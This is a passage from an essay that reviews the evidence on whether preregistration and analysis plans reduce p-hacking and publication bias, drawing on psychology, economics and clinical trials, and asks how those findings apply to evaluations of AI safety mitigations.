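The two psychology studies are hard to reconcile because they counted results differently. Ordinary papers had a positive rate of 96% in one and 68% in the other. Scheel and colleagues looked only at each paper's first hypothesis and counted partial support as positive. Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result in unregistered papers, but only the results that matched registered hypotheses in preregistered ones. If minor results are less often positive, this rule could have hidden a real difference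 between the two kinds of paper.

Vaccaro writes that early evidence suggests preregistration is working, because preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This fairly describes Registered Reports, but the matched comparison doesn't support it for ordinary preregistration. Registered Reports add early peer review and guaranteed publication to the time-stamped plan, and those additions may matter more than the plan itself.

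### Detailed plans in economics

Economists can register a trial with the American Economic Association by giving a few basic facts, and can choose whether to attach a detailed analysis plan. Because the plan is optional, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could separate the effect of registering from the effect of planning in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of the 83 had a plan.

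They looked for p-hacking by comparing how many results barely reached significance at the usual 5% threshold with how many barely missed it. An excess of results that barely reached it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to get significant results or that journals rejected the results that fell short. This excess was about as large in preregistered trials as in unregistered ones. But among preregistered trials, the share of borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers had attached an analysis plan. At the 10% threshold, the plan made no difference.

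Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how many times likelier a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one:

| Trials | Relative chance of publication |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

Trials registered without a plan look worse than trials nobody preregistered, which would be odd if plans caused the whole gap between the last two rows. Selection could explain this, because careful researchers may attach plans while researchers who only want to satisfy a journal may register without one. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted the borderline comparison for journal, year and some author characteristics, but not for how careful the researchers were. In the same comparison, trials with a plan also didn't differ significantly from unregistered trials.

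Brodeur and colleagues hadn't preregistered their analysis of plans, so it was exploratory, and their finding that plans help is less convincing than their finding that registration alone does little. Both findings might change under a stricter definition of preregistration. They counted a trial as preregistered if its authors registered it before it ended, and only 29 articles would qualify if registration had to come before the start.

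### Registered studies with unclear questions

A plan can specify the analysis in advance without making the question clear. *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 50 trial protocols published in October 2020, nearly a year after ICH finalised its rules on estimands. None of the protocols stated its full estimand, and in 37 of them (74%) the reviewers couldn't work it out.

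| Part of the estimand | Protocols in which reviewers couldn't determine it |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0% |
| Treatments | 20% |
| Summary measure | 34% |
| Population | 36% |
| Handling of events such as stopping treatment | 60% |

Kahan and colleagues discuss a trial of cabazitaxel, a drug for advanced prostate cancer, which reported that the drug improved quality of life. The investigators stopped recording quality of life once a patient's cancer progressed, and their statistical model filled in the missing values as if it had not. The trial therefore estimated the drug's effect in a hypothetical world where no patient's cancer progressed and no patient died. Registering that analysis in advance would have prevented the investigators from changing it, but few readers would have realised what it estimated.

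The later review by Cro and colleagues also checked protocols and analysis plans, which were available for 231 of its trials. Only four fully stated the estimand. More recently, *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* examined 73 trials that randomised groups, such as clinics or schools, instead of individuals. All were published between October 2023 and January 2024, and none described its estimand.

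Every protocol in the first review stated its outcome, which trial registries require. Researchers seem to write down what forms require, which supports giving the comparator and the target population their own fields, as the one-page statement does.

Audits of registrations in economics and political science found similar problems. Brodeur and colleagues cite one that found most registrations too thin to help readers much, and another that found a set of 195 analysis plans not comprehensive enough for their purpose. They also cite a comparison of registered survey experiments with the resulting publications. In that comparison, about 40% of the studies left at least one experimental condition out of the publication, and about 70% left out at least one outcome.

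Researchers also change their plans after registering them. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that investigators often altered the primary outcome after the listed start or completion date, and that such changes were associated with a statistically significant result. Some changes are justified, but readers need to know about them. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 519 experimental economists. When reviewing a paper, 70% said they checked the registration at least some of the time, but respondents disagreed about who was responsible for checking it.

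### A retracted paper about rigour

In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, including several leading advocates of preregistration, published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had produced 16 new findings and then tried to replicate one another's work. They used large samples, preregistration, confirmatory tests and openly shared methods. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of replication attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% in earlier projects, and concluded that these practices could make new findings highly replicable.

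The laboratories had registered their individual experiments, but the project as a whole had set out to study something else, the "decline effect", in which an effect seems to shrink as researchers keep testing it. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out that the registered plan did not include the analysis behind the paper's title, although the paper said it did. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors were also concerned that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other concerns.

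Even a correctly registered analysis would have lacked a suitable comparison group. No laboratory investigated similar ideas without the four practices, so nobody knows how often findings made without them would have replicated. The earlier 50% figure came from attempts to replicate published studies on other topics. The four laboratories chose their 16 findings after pilot studies, and may have picked effects that were unusually easy to reproduce. They could have answered the causal question by randomly assigning promising pilot results to ordinary or rigorous methods, then replicating both sets. To learn what preregistration contributed, they would also have had to vary it separately from sample size.

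The registration was still useful. Without a dated plan to compare with the paper, critics would have found it much harder to show that the question had changed.

### Objections and replies

Some psychologists object that preregistration can't repair weak theory. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if every finding in psychology were replicable, the field could still be collecting unconnected results instead of building cumulative knowledge. This is correct, and it applies to mitigations. A developer could register and confirm a prediction that a filter works on 1,000 prompts without learning why it works, and so would have little idea whether it will work on the next attack. But registration can help test an explanation. If the developer thinks a filter misses slang, it can register the prediction that the filter will fail on slang versions of prompts it now blocks.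 If the filter succeeds on those prompts, the explanation is probably wrong.

Another objection is that researchers will treat registration as a formality. Evidence from economics gives this some support. Since 2018, the American Economic Association has required authors who submit field experiments to its journals to register them. Yet in an earlier version of their paper, Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35% of the test statistics in those journals came from preregistered articles. Many authors may have complied by registering after the trial ended. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that plans might stop being a sign of credibility if journals made them compulsory. Fewer than a quarter of the economists whom Imai and colleagues surveyed wanted their professional associations to mandate preregistration. The best reply is that registration does little good if nobody reads the plan, so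 someone should check it before the study and compare it with the report afterwards, as editors do for Registered Reports. This takes more work than keeping a registry.

The objection about delay is the most serious one for AI safety. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a survey in which researchers said that preregistration could lengthen projects and add stress, though the researchers recommended it overall. Some costs are smaller than critics fear. In the study by van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered papers spent about as long in peer review as non-preregistered ones (258 versus 269 days). Plans can also be short. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog recommends a very simple document in some cases, and suggests that researchers ask what they would show if they had only one table or figure.

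Developers can still deploy an urgent fix immediately, because preregistration restricts only what they can later claim about it. A short delay in announcing that a mitigation works is usually harmless, while a false announcement might lead the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The delay is harder to justify for full Registered Reports, because a model could be obsolete before reviewers approve the plan.

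Many of the economists surveyed also expected preregistration to reduce creativity, but the limited evidence on Registered Reports is reassuring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the Registered Reports as much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative.

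### Which findings apply to AI evaluations?

The findings from audits of estimands probably carry over best to AI evaluations. Stating a clear question is no easier for an AI evaluator than for a doctor, and preregistering a vague plan doesn't improve it in either field.

The evidence on p-hacking is harder to apply to AI evaluations. Brodeur and colleagues found relatively little p-hacking in randomised economics trials, perhaps partly because a trial is expensive to repeat. AI evaluations are cheaper to rerun, so evaluators have more opportunity to p-hack. Preregistration may therefore prevent more p-hacking in AI evaluations, provided that evaluators can't run the study before registering it.

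A heart trial that costs more than $500,000 a year is hard to repeat, but an outsider can often test a filter for an open model on new prompts in an afternoon. In such cases, an independent replication is better evidence than any registration. Preregistration matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as those about production traffic or a comparator that only the company has.

Most claims that a mitigation reduced harmful outputs come from developers testing their own products. Drug companies have the same conflict of interest, and Brodeur and colleagues cite a study which found that registration requirements reduced the bias towards sponsors' drugs. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, companies helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, and 21 of those still failed to show a benefit. However, a public institute also funded those trials and was directly involved in most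 of them. An AI company that writes, runs and reports its own evaluation has no such partner, so the drug evidence is stronger support for combining registration with outside control than for registration alone.

Companies can also decide not to publish. The largest difference in the psychology studies, 96% versus 44% positive results, involved Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the result. AI developers could imitate this by giving an outside evaluator the right to publish the registered result. AI conferences could offer Registered Reports, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that AI venues currently don't even require preregistration.

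AI researchers could also test preregistration more directly than other fields have. They could give evaluation teams a mitigation that does nothing, without telling them so, randomly assign half the teams to register their plans, and count how many in each group report that it works. If 30% of the unregistered teams and 10% of the registered ones falsely reported success, the experiment would need about 60 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers could add mitigations with known effects to check whether registration also makes teams miss real improvements.
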